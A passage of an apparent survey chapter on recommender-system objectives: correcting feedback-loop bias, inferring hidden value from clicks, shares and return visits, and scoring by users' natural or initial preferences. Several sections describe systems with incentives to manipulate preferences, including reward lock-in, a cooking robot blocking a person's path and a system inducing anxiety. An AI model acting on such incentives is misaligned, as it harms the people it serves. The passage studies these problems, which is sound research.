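The 1/p is the ordinary inverse weight. The t − k makes up for the later rounds in which the system could not show the pair again. Suppose there are ten pairs, it is round 5, and the rating comes from round 3. If the system had picked at random from the eight pairs left in round 3, p would be 1/8 and the weight 10. A likely recommendation, with p = 1/2, gets a weight of 4.6, and an unlikely one, with p = 1/20, gets 20.7. The unlikely one therefore counts about four and a half times as much as the likely one under CAFL, compared with ten times under ordinary inverse weighting. By round 10, every pair has a rating, and all the weights equal 10 because there is no selection left to correct.

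Krauth and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased under three assumptions:

- Showing someone an item doesn't affect how she or anyone else rates other items in the same round.
- A person would respond to a given item in the same way in every round.
- For every person and item, there was at least one round in which the system could have shown that item to that person.

The last two together replace positivity. When the system can't show a pair in the current round, CAFL uses the response from a round in which it could, which is valid only if the response would be the same now. This requirement is weaker than positivity, but it still excludes a system that never shows subtitled films to people in some region.

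The assumption about other items is also strong. Exposure bias occurs when a model's past recommendations affect behaviour and so the data it learns from. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) lists two sources of it: overexposure, when the system shows some items more often than others, and competition, when an item tends to appear beside unusually popular or unpopular alternatives. A good documentary that always appears next to a hit will get few clicks however often people see it. Weights based on how often the system showed the documentary don't correct for the effect of the hit, but a model of how people choose from a whole slate can.

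### What CAFL achieved in simulation

Krauth and colleagues compared CAFL with other corrections in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. Each model learned from 20 ratings per user and then predicted the user's ratings of randomly chosen items. The mean squared error was 2.001 with no correction, 1.990 with weights based on item popularity, 1.896 with a correction for feedback loops by Pan and colleagues (2021), and 1.818 with CAFL, about 9 percent lower than with no correction.

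The conditions suited the method because the probabilities were known, every unseen item had some chance of appearing, and the simulated users' tastes never changed. In two other simulated environments, CAFL also improved on uncorrected training, but a model that learned from randomly chosen items did better than CAFL in most cases.

Krauth and colleagues also checked for homogenisation, in which users' recommendations become more alike than their tastes. They measured the similarity of two users' lists by dividing the number of items recommended to both by the number recommended to either. In an environment built from real film ratings, the feedback loop made users' lists more alike, as in the earlier example of the two drama viewers, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the other environment, both CAFL and the model trained on random data produced more similar lists than the uncorrected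 system did, so lists can be similar even without biased data. The researchers suspect that the type of model and the amount of data sometimes matter more than the loop.

In simulations based on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that the recommender and the dataset affected how much demand concentrated on popular items and how alike users became. Each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. Biased data may not fully explain these results, because the choices simulated users made without the recommender also depended on what they and others had chosen before.

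### If the preference itself moves

All these corrections assume that there is one preference to recover. If recommendations change preferences, even a perfect correction recovers no single thing.

Suppose many users follow Ana's rules and the platform chooses their second-session items at random, so there is no selection to correct. If it showed outrage clips to 90 percent of these users in the first session, the clips are worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 on average in the second. If it showed them to 10 percent, they are worth 3.5. Both are correct interventional averages. They differ because do(show item) stops the choice of the present item from biasing the estimate but does not remove the effect of past recommendations on taste.

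Pooling the sessions doesn't help. If the platform chose at random in all three sessions and averaged the results, it would value history films at 4.3, outrage clips at 4.1 and language lessons at 1.9, but Ana's tastes never match those values.

Krauth and colleagues' extension to preferences that vary with the date doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the effect of recommendations. It also conflicts with an assumption CAFL needs when positivity fails, that a person responds the same way in every round.

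Work that corrects for both loops is hard to find. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulation or with live users. They selected papers on data loops and treated influence loops as a separate type. The nearest recent method may be CausalEPP, from *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025). It corrects for over-promoting popular items while tracking how each user's liking for them changes. But tracking that change doesn't show how much of it the recommender caused. A correction for both loops would need to estimate the recommender's effect on taste as well as the probability of each recommendation.

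Defenders of the fixed-preference view can reply that tastes only need to stay stable for a few weeks, so that a platform can estimate them over that period and then start again. The KuaiRand data provide some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues used random insertions from nine days in April 2022 to measure how far each category's ordinary average was from its random one. When they applied those differences to the first eight days of May, the corrected averages missed the new random ones by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.053 for a single correction across all categories. These are averages over many people, though, so individual tastes could have moved in opposite directions without affecting them.

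A field experiment also fits the idea that users have a stable taste the system had missed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The platform boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and the increase persisted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think that many users already liked celebrity content, but the system had shown them too little of it to detect this. If so, the boost kept people up later by correcting the system's estimate of their tastes. The clips may instead have created some of the taste, which is hard to rule out from behaviour alone.

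Shorter periods also make the correction harder, because the platform can show each person fewer items, which makes the weights larger and noisier. Starting again every few weeks doesn't protect anyone's original taste either. Each new estimate can be accurate for its own period while the successive estimates follow whatever changes the recommendations cause. If Ana liked outrage clips best from the start, a platform that estimated her taste perfectly before every session would still shift it, just as the myopic system did.

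## Serving a hidden value inferred from several signals

A platform with an unbiased estimate of how people respond to an item still has to work out what the response means. People click because they are curious, scroll out of habit, and watch the next video because autoplay started it. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead moved up the list and attracted more attention. The same song could succeed in one group and fail in another, and its quality, as measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its popularity.

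One approach is to treat value as a hidden cause of behaviour, alongside impulse, habit and the interface, and to infer it from several signals together. The platform then tries to serve r(x, uₜ) and uses engagement only as evidence of it.

### Two processes in one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. In their model, the platform aims to make its users as well off as possible but observes only their behaviour, so any harm it does comes from misreading them rather than from a conflict over profit.

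The user scrolls through a stream of items. An impulsive process, "system 1", reacts to each item as it comes. A reflective process, "system 2", looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective process's preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the content:

- **Value (v̄)** is the average worth of an item to the reflective process while it still wants more.
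- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective process still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

W is what the user could gain per step by doing something else. A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective process wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Impulse then keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

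expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero. The table shows some cases with W = 1 and v̄ = 3.

| Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

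A session of five items can be worth 1 or 10 to the user, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. If the platform makes its content steadily more moreish, sessions lengthen until p, the measure of moreishness, reaches 0.8. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, and engagement falls from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility.

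Some moreishness can still be good for her, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v̄ equals 3 + p and q stays at 0.5, her utility is highest when p is about 0.29. Session length is highest when p is about 0.85, but her utility there is again zero.

### When engagement and utility part

The same paper shows that whenever the content that maximises session length is strictly worse for the user than the content that maximises her utility, the session-maximising content must have either higher moreishness, or a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case doesn't require any impulse. A series of long instructional videos can keep someone watching when one short video would have taught her the same thing.

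There is also a condition under which maximising session length does little harm. Suppose p is never above ε, and v̄ is always within δ of some number v₀. The loss of utility is then at most

2δ · L + ε(v₀ + δ)/(1 − ε),

where L is the expected session length under the content that is best for the user. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and L = 2, she loses at most about 0.56. Engagement is therefore a reasonable target when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

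To find out whether its content meets this condition, a platform needs evidence other than session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking how many people visit on a given day. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, moreishness is a likely cause. The platform can also insert a break into the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while those who were staying only on impulse get a chance to leave. Both tests depend on the designer's assumptions about what a missed visit or an early exit means, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these assumptions can't come from the data alone.

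Their model also keeps v̄, q and p the same however much the user has watched, so it covers a person who watches more tonight than she wants to, but not one who gradually comes to want more. They mention habit formation as something for later models to add.

### Combining signals

Platforms record many kinds of behaviour besides session length, and some are better evidence of value than others. Suppose a user values half the items she sees. She clicks on 60 percent of the items she values and 50 percent of the others. She shares 10 percent of the items she values and 2 percent of the others. Suppose clicks and shares are independent given value, which means that once we know whether she values an item, knowing whether she clicked on it doesn't help us predict whether she will share it.

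The odds that a user values an item start at 1 to 1. A click multiplies them by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability that she values it from 0.5 to 0.55. A share multiplies the odds by another 0.1/0.02 = 5, which brings them to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. The click adds little because she clicks on items she doesn't value nearly as often as on items she does.

The independence assumption affects the answer. If users have to click on an item before they can share it, every share includes a click, so the click adds no evidence beyond the share. The odds after both are then 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. Assuming independence causes only a small error here, but the error can be much larger with real data.

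The example also assumes figures for how people behave towards items they value and items they don't. A platform doesn't have these figures because no one observes value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to obtain them from a single trusted signal, called an anchor.

### How an anchor identifies value

In Milli and colleagues' method, value is a hidden variable V that equals 1 if the user values the item and 0 if they don't. The designer draws a network showing which behaviours depend on value and on one another, then chooses an anchor A, a behaviour for which the designer is willing to state P(V = 1 | A = 1). If the anchor is pressing a "report" button, for example, the designer might set this probability near zero. The system then ranks items by P(V = 1 | all behaviours).

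The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else a user has done, her chance of giving the anchor signal depends on whether she values the item.
2. The anchor signal doesn't influence any other behaviour in the network.
3. Once she has given the signal, the other behaviours that influence it say nothing more about whether she values the item.

Suppose the anchor is a "See less often" button. Users value half of their notifications and never press the button on those. If they press it on 5 percent of all notifications, they must press it on 10 percent of the ones they don't value. If they press it on 4 percent of the notifications whose video they watched, then 4/10, or 40 percent, of those notifications were unwanted. A notification whose video was watched therefore has a 0.6 probability of being valued.

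This calculation assumes that people press the button on unwanted notifications at the same rate whatever else they do, but the rate can differ between patterns of behaviour. Milli and colleagues prove that if the first assumption holds and the designer knows the rate for each pattern, the log determines the probability of value for every pattern. For each pattern, the log gives two equations in two unknowns: the share of notifications that show the pattern and have value, and the share that show it and have no value.

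The other two assumptions let the designer work out the rates from the log and a few other inputs: the overall share of items that users value, the meaning of the anchor, and how often the behaviours that lead to the anchor occur when users value an item and when they don't.

### The application at Twitter

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data from millions of Twitter users, on notifications chosen by machine learning. Their anchor was "See less often", and they assumed that no one who pressed it valued the notification. They compared three networks. The first treated all behaviours as independent, given whether the user valued the notification. The second added requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The third also allowed clicking or opening a notification to affect the chance of pressing "See less often". Each column gives the probability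 that a user valued the notification, given the behaviour on the left.

| Behaviour | Independent signals | With requirements | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stay more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The first network failed badly: most of its estimates were negative, and Milli and colleagues set those to zero. The button example shows how this can happen. People often click on a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. If they press "See less often" on 15 percent of the notifications they click, the same division implies that 150 percent of those notifications are unwanted, and the probability of value becomes −0.5. Even in the second network, most behaviours lowered the probability below the starting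 value of 0.5. The estimates became plausible only when the network accounted for people needing information before they judge.

The full network also picked up differences that would be hard to set by hand. A long stay in the app gave a probability of 0.906 after a user opened a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 after a click in the notifications tab, because those users were already in the app.

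The result depends on several numbers that were not in the log. Milli and colleagues set the overall probability of value to 0.5, which they consider harmless because it only rescales the scores. How users' behaviour differs between items they value and items they don't matters more. To estimate this, they used one log of notifications sent at random and another of notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the first and half of the second. If people opened 5 percent of the random notifications and 15 percent of the chosen ones, the estimate would be that they open 25 percent of the notifications they value.

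Some people presumably value some random notifications. Milli and colleagues also warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicks for reasons other than value. If so, the new measure would count some of the old system's clickbait as evidence of value.

They built the method to measure something other than engagement, so they don't judge it by engagement. Their evidence is that the full network ranks behaviours in a sensible order, with replies above clicks. But they revised the network after an earlier version gave an order they didn't expect, so the sensible order is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the network in advance. They list stronger tests, such as whether the scores predict survey answers and whether more people complain or leave once the system uses the scores, but report no results for them.

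### Reading value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) base their method on user retention. They argue that content with only impulsive appeal may bring a user back soon, but not in the long run.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, a random series of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. A user's rate of arrival at time t is

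λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁d₁·e^(−d₁(t − t′)) + a₂d₂·e^(−d₂(t − t′)) ],

where the sum runs over her earlier visits t′, and μ is her background rate. Each visit has an impulsive effect, marked 1, and a utility effect, marked 2. The number a is how many further visits the effect directly triggers on average, and d is how fast it fades. The model assumes that d₁ is larger than d₂, so impulse fades faster.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, time is in days, and d₁ = 4 and d₂ = 1, as in most of the paper's simulations. Just after a visit, impulse adds 1 to the daily rate and utility adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds about 0.02 and utility about 0.09.

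A session's contents determine its a₁ and a₂. Each user has two lists of numbers, one for what tempts her and one for what is useful to her. The model combines each list with the average of the items in the session, using the multiply-and-add rule from matrix factorisation, and rescales the result to between 0 and 0.5. The platform estimates both lists from the times and contents of her visits, then ranks items by the utility list alone.

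Agarwal and colleagues prove that two different sets of parameters can't produce the same pattern of triggered visits, and that with enough data the estimates approach the true values. The proof assumes that the two effects fade at different rates and that the platform knows the rule that turns session contents into a₁ and a₂. The sessions must also vary enough to reveal every dimension of the user's taste, and there must be some interval during which she would see the same items whenever she arrived.

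The proof also requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on the times of the user's earlier visits. An ordinary recommender breaks this condition if it learns from visits. A platform using this method would break it too, because it would choose items using estimates based on those times.

All the tests used data simulated from the model itself. The estimates improved with more data and with a larger gap between the two fading rates. When the rates were equal, the method could not separate the two lists. Ranking by the estimated utility list gave the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both lists, which stood in for engagement, gave little more than half as much utility, even when temptation and utility conflicted only slightly.

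The method may also need a lot of data. The experiment on fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who visited ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar users, which would help only if the platform could identify them without already knowing what they value.

The proof shows only that, with unlimited data, an effect that fades quickly can be separated from one that fades slowly, not that the slow one is utility. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that isn't meeting their goals. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to utility than engagement is, and cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are correlated.

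*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links value to the rate of visits, which rises when recommendations are useful enough and falls otherwise. Its model adds a level of interest that long use depletes, because without it good recommendations would make visits increase forever. But useful content can also reduce visits, since someone who has learned how to fix a tap has no reason to watch another video about it.

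### When the recommender shapes the signals

A recommender can change what an ordinary signal means. In the example with clicks and shares, suppose the system starts to favour posts that people share out of anger, until users share 10 percent of the items they don't value, the same rate as for items they do value. A share is then no evidence of value, and the probability that a user values an item they clicked and shared should be 0.55. A platform using the old figures would still estimate 0.86, and would show more of these posts because of the error.

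Milli and colleagues' method can correct this by refitting the model to new data. They give the example of video views, which presumably became weaker evidence once Twitter began playing videos automatically. Refitting works only if the anchor keeps its meaning, because the designer set that meaning by hand and the model provides no way to check it.

The anchor can change too. At the start, Ana might press "See less often" on an outrage clip. After the clips have shifted her taste, she has no reason to press it. Her use of the button may accurately reflect her current preferences both times, so the fall in presses would look like an improvement in the recommendations.

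Users can also give signals to influence the system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides on reflection whether to open an item but stays on it impulsively. Suppose she spends an average of 20 minutes on a tempting item and 5 on a more rewarding one. To make the rewarding item the better choice for a system that maximises time spent, she has to open the tempting one fewer than a quarter of the times it is recommended, giving up whatever she would have enjoyed in it. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead she has to look.

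That result supports giving people a button like Twitter's, but it also makes the button harder to use as an anchor. A user might press "See less often" on a video she enjoyed because she doesn't want an evening of similar ones. Whether she valued the video then depends on what the designer means by value, and a designer who assumes that a press always means zero value decides this without asking her.

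The recommender can also influence return visits in this way. If it gives Ana a lasting taste for outrage clips, the clips will keep bringing her back, and their effect on her visits will fade slowly. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count that effect as utility. It would count a lasting interest in languages the same way, and the visit times would not show which of the two interests she would have been glad to acquire.

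*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a related problem. The system treats preferences as fixed, but its recommendations pull users' preferences towards whatever it shows. Under some conditions it still learns the population's preferences correctly. When it relies more on its current best guesses and tries fewer alternatives, it can polarise users' preferences. A system can therefore estimate preferences accurately while also changing them, as in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues.

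Suppose a method could measure the hidden value perfectly. If Ana's 8 for outrage clips were partly impulse, and their value to her had stayed at 3, then B, B, B would score 9 and A, A, C would score 17, so the system would stop showing her the clips. If her taste had changed and the 8 reflected only value, the system would still choose B, B, B, as it did under the real-time objective.

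## Serving the preferences a person would have had without the recommender

If the recommender caused Ana to value outrage clips at 8, her satisfaction is weak evidence that it chose well. One response is to score the recommender's choices by preferences it did not influence. It could still change what Ana wants, but doing so would no longer raise its score.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) credit Everitt and colleagues (2021) with a formal result. If a recommender serves the preferences a person would have had if she had never used it, it has no incentive to manipulate her preferences. Much then depends on how one describes the world in which she never used it.

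### Initial and natural preferences

The simplest description is that she would have stayed as she was. The platform takes her preferences at the first step, u₁, and scores every choice by them. The best policy maximises

E_π[ Σₜ r(xₜ, u₁) ].

Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this objective initial reward. It scores every session by Ana's starting taste, under which history films are worth 5 and nothing else is worth more, so it selects A, A, A, for a total of 15. By the third session Ana has her grown taste and would value a language lesson at 7, but the objective still scores the lesson at 1. It leaves out a change in taste that the recommender didn't cause, since Ana acquires the same taste when she watches history films on her own.

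Natural preferences include such changes. They develop over time as they would have under the baseline policy π₀, and the best policy maximises

E_π[ Σₜ Σᵤ P(uₜ = u | π₀) · r(xₜ, u) ].

Here P(uₜ = u | π₀) is the probability that the person would have preferences u at time t under the baseline. An item's score is its average value across the preferences she might have had by then. Without a recommender, Ana's tastes are Starting, Starting and Grown, so the objective selects A, A, C, with a score of 17. The sequence B, B, B, which was best under the real-time objective, scores 9.

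### The fully informed user

To use natural preferences, a designer has to know how a person would develop under the baseline. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues approach this through "safe shifts", changes in preference that the designer is prepared to trust. They name a few that seem unlikely to be harmful, without trying to sort all changes into good and bad. They then measure how far a policy moves people's preferences from these and flag large departures for investigation. A flagged change may turn out to be harmless, because no list of safe changes is complete.

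Their first candidate, which they call very crude, is no change at all from the initial preferences. Their second is natural change, which they define by imagining an "omniscient" user who can directly access all the content, process it, and fully control how her preferences develop. A real user, by contrast, forms her tastes from the small and biased selection that a recommender shows her.

Nobody can collect data from an omniscient user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who sees random slates with the same mix of content as the whole catalogue. The recommender then has no control over what she sees, so it can't give her a false impression of what is available.

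The substitute is far from the ideal, though, in which a person can take in everything and choose among it. She instead sees a random handful of items, most of which she would never have looked for. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking.

Random slates also changed users' preferences in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. The simulated users expect future feeds to look like the current one, but with even more of its most common items, and they drift towards preferences that would make such a feed more rewarding. They adapted to random slates in the same way, and their preferences moved towards the region opposite the one where the trained recommenders pushed them.

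### Measuring the departure from a safe change

Carroll and colleagues measure the distance between the changes a policy causes and the safe ones by

D = Σₜ E[ r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ) ],

where xₜ is the item the person chooses under the policy, uₜ is the preferences she has by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences she would have had after a safe change. The distance is large when she values what she gets much more than her safe self would have. If several safe developments are possible, they average over them. For Ana, with no recommender as the baseline, the figures are:

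| Items shown | Value by her actual tastes | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| A, A, C | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| A, A, A | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B, C | 12 | 5 | −1 |

Both versions flag B, B, B. The version based on initial preferences also flags A, A, C, even though the recommender didn't affect Ana's tastes there. Subtracting the distance from the real-time score gives the score under the safe preferences (for B, B, B, 19 − 10 = 9). Maximising the natural score is therefore the same as maximising real-time reward with a penalty equal to the full distance.

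The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. The sequence B, B, C shifts Ana's taste for two sessions, yet its distance from natural preferences is negative. The language lesson in the third session is worth only 1 to Ana after she has watched the clips, but it would have been worth 7 if she had not. This drop cancels the extra value she got from the second clip. A measure that compares only the value of the items shown can therefore miss a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs, and one that compared Ana's values for all three kinds of item would have detected the shift.

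### Four baselines for Ana

"Without the recommender" could mean that Ana has no such service, that the service shows random items, that it shows the newest posts from accounts she follows, or that she uses a competitor. These baselines give her different natural tastes, so the same definition selects different items. In the table, the random service picks one of the three kinds with equal probability, and Ana watches whatever it picks. The newest posts are a clip in the first session and history films after that, and the competitor shows her only clips.

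| Baseline | Ana's natural tastes | Items selected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | Starting, Starting, Grown | A, A, C | 17 |
| Random items | Mixed after the first session | A, B, B | 14.3 |
| Newest posts first | Starting, Shifted, Starting | A, B, A | 18 |
| Competitor | Starting, Shifted, Shifted | A, B, B | 21 |

With random items, the outrage clips return because they make up a third of what Ana would see. After one random session she has the shifted taste with probability 1/3, so in the second session clips are worth 4.7 on average and history films 4. In the third session the averages are 4.7 for clips, 4 for history films and 3.7 for language lessons.

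The averaging also brings back the problem of comparing one self with another. In the second session, two thirds of the possible Anas prefer history films to clips, by 5 to 3. The remaining third prefer clips, by 8 to 2, and their preference is strong enough to give clips the higher average. If the strength of preferences can't be compared across different tastes, this result has no clear meaning.

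The result also depends on the mix of items in the catalogue. If clips made up more than a quarter of it and Ana watched items drawn at random, clips would have the highest score in the second session. If they made up a tenth, the definition would select A, A, C. Anyone who uploads enough clips can therefore change what counts as Ana's natural preference.

Random slates are much easier to defend if people choose from them instead of watching whatever comes up. If every slate offered Ana the three kinds in equal shares, and she chose according to the earlier choice model with β = 1, she would pick a clip about 12 percent of the time in the first session and 22 percent in the second. The definition would then select A, A, C again, with a score of 15.3. The case for random slates therefore depends on how much choice they leave the user, and a slate of ten items from a catalogue of millions leaves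 her little.

A chronological feed has the advantage that Ana chose whom to follow. But it favors accounts that post often, and in the example the timing of a single clip changes what she ought to see in the second session.

Switching to the competitor is perhaps the most realistic account of what Ana would do if the platform closed, but it is the worst standard, because it lets the platform serve a taste that the competitor would have given her. Under A, B, B, Ana still has her starting taste in the second session, so the clip is worth 3 to her and a history film would be worth 5. The platform shows her the clip anyway and shifts her taste itself. Two platforms that each used the other as a baseline could both justify showing her clips. No sequence is worth more than 19 by the tastes she would actually have, so the score of 21 does not mean she is better off.

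The first of the four fits the argument best, because the others replace one outside influence on Ana with another. It is also the hardest to observe, since a platform has no log of people who don't use it.

### When the baseline starts

A platform that adopts natural preferences today has usually been influencing its users for years. Carroll and colleagues (2022) distinguish between asking how an existing user's preferences would develop if the platform switched to the baseline now and asking what her preferences would be if it had used the baseline from her first visit. They call the preferences in the second case counterfactual preferences. They warn that a platform that asks the first question can miss harm, because the user's preferences may already have moved to an extreme.

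Suppose the platform showed Ana clips in the first session and then began serving her natural preferences, with no service as the baseline. If the baseline starts from the present, her natural taste in the second session is the shifted one she already has. She would then watch a history film on her own, which would return her to her starting taste for the third session. The platform would therefore show her a clip in the second session and a history film in the third. If the baseline starts from her first visit, her natural tastes for those sessions are Starting and Grown, and the platform would show her a history film, then a language lesson.

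Only the comparison from the first visit counts her liking for clips as an effect of the recommender. But following that comparison doesn't undo the effect, so she gets items she now values little. The history film is worth 2 to her when she could have had a clip worth 8, and the language lesson is worth 1 because she hasn't had time to develop a taste for it.

### Lock-in

A system that serves a user's initial preferences will keep serving them even if they are bad. Carroll and colleagues (2024) return to Bob and suppose that he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. The best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he lost his belief for some other reason, the best policy would be to convert him back, against his wishes at that point. They call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from discussions of whether advanced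 AI could fix a whole society's values in place.

Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he may say he wants to stay there. Relying on the first measurement can also be a problem when the user was under no harmful influence at the time. If a platform kept using the preferences it measured when a user joined at 13, it would be serving a child's tastes to an adult.

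Ana's example leaves out one cause of lock-in, because she watches whatever the system shows her. Real users choose according to their current preferences, so a system that scores those choices by older preferences has an incentive to control the current ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a person and a robot prepare soup together. The person at first cares only about the score and about delivering finished dishes, but she enjoys each task more with practice. After putting one onion in a pot, she would value adding onions as much as delivering dishes and would spend less time on deliveries. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block her way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score.

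The same reason can also lead a system to change someone. In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. Judged by his initial preferences, a system does best by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which he would have rated at 0, the best possible score, before the change but now rates at −5.

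Serving natural preferences reduces lock-in to the extent that people's preferences would have changed under the baseline. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories after a year on his own, the system has no reason to keep showing them to him after that. If he would have remained a believer, serving his natural preferences locks him in as firmly as serving his initial ones.

### Influence as a side effect

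Under either definition, a system can still change people when the content that scores best also changes them. Suppose again that clips are worth 6 to Ana's starting taste, and that she would still watch history films if left alone, perhaps because she would never come across the clips. Her natural tastes remain Starting, Starting and Grown, and the best items by those tastes are clips, clips and a language lesson. The natural-preference definition therefore selects B, B, C, which scores 19. No other sequence scores as high, so this definition creates an influence incentive here. The initial-preference definition does too, since it selects B, B, B, with a score of 18.

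By the third session, the clips have changed Ana's taste, and the language lesson is worth 1 to her. The system has changed her preferences and then served the ones she would have had without it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) accept side effects of this kind. They call something like a person's preferences "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write down and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. Their method scores each action by the total reward that would follow if the person's preferences developed as they would have after a default action. It uses those same preferences to work out how she would behave, so it also removes the reason for control in the cooking game. The system can still plan ahead for other things, such as the cost of bandwidth, but it gains nothing by changing what people want.

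This method starts a new comparison at every decision, so it takes as given whatever preferences the person has by then. In the example where clips are worth 6 at the start, it would show Ana a clip in the first session, start from her shifted taste in the second, and end up with B, B, B. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments can't identify the quantities the method requires, except for effects one step ahead.

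Farquhar and colleagues argue that side effects are acceptable if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled carelessly or roughly. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. They describe proving that a system is stable as an open problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that many real settings would qualify as stable, and point out that Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender did not. Carroll and colleagues therefore count side effects in their definition of an influence incentive.

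In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the baseline is a service that shows proper news. Readers would go on trusting such a service, and trusting readers rate clickbait higher, so natural preferences favour clickbait at every step. The actual reader becomes disillusioned after the first clickbait headline but keeps getting more, because the objective uses only the preferences of a reader who never saw any. Carroll and colleagues chose news as the baseline because they expect that a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would show it by default, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

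### The would-be poet

Another of their examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate being one.

Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so his initial and natural preferences are the same. Optimising for either means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet. Neither objective counts the ratings he gives as a poet, so the result would be the same however low they were. The real-time objective, which did so badly with Bob, would leave the poet alone.

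This isn't obviously a mistake. The man knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people endure years of misery for things they care about. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems undesirable to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal he no longer holds. Their reply applies more strongly to a system that keeps pushing him to write than to one that helps him begin. A friend who encouraged him to start would probably stop once he said he hated it, whereas a system that serves his initial or natural preferences need not respond to his complaint.

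### Giving up on improvement

People often welcome a recommender's influence. Someone may be glad that a video service got her interested in astronomy. Carroll and colleagues note that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, are meant mainly to change people for the better. If a change would not occur under the baseline, a system evaluated by natural preferences gets no credit for it.

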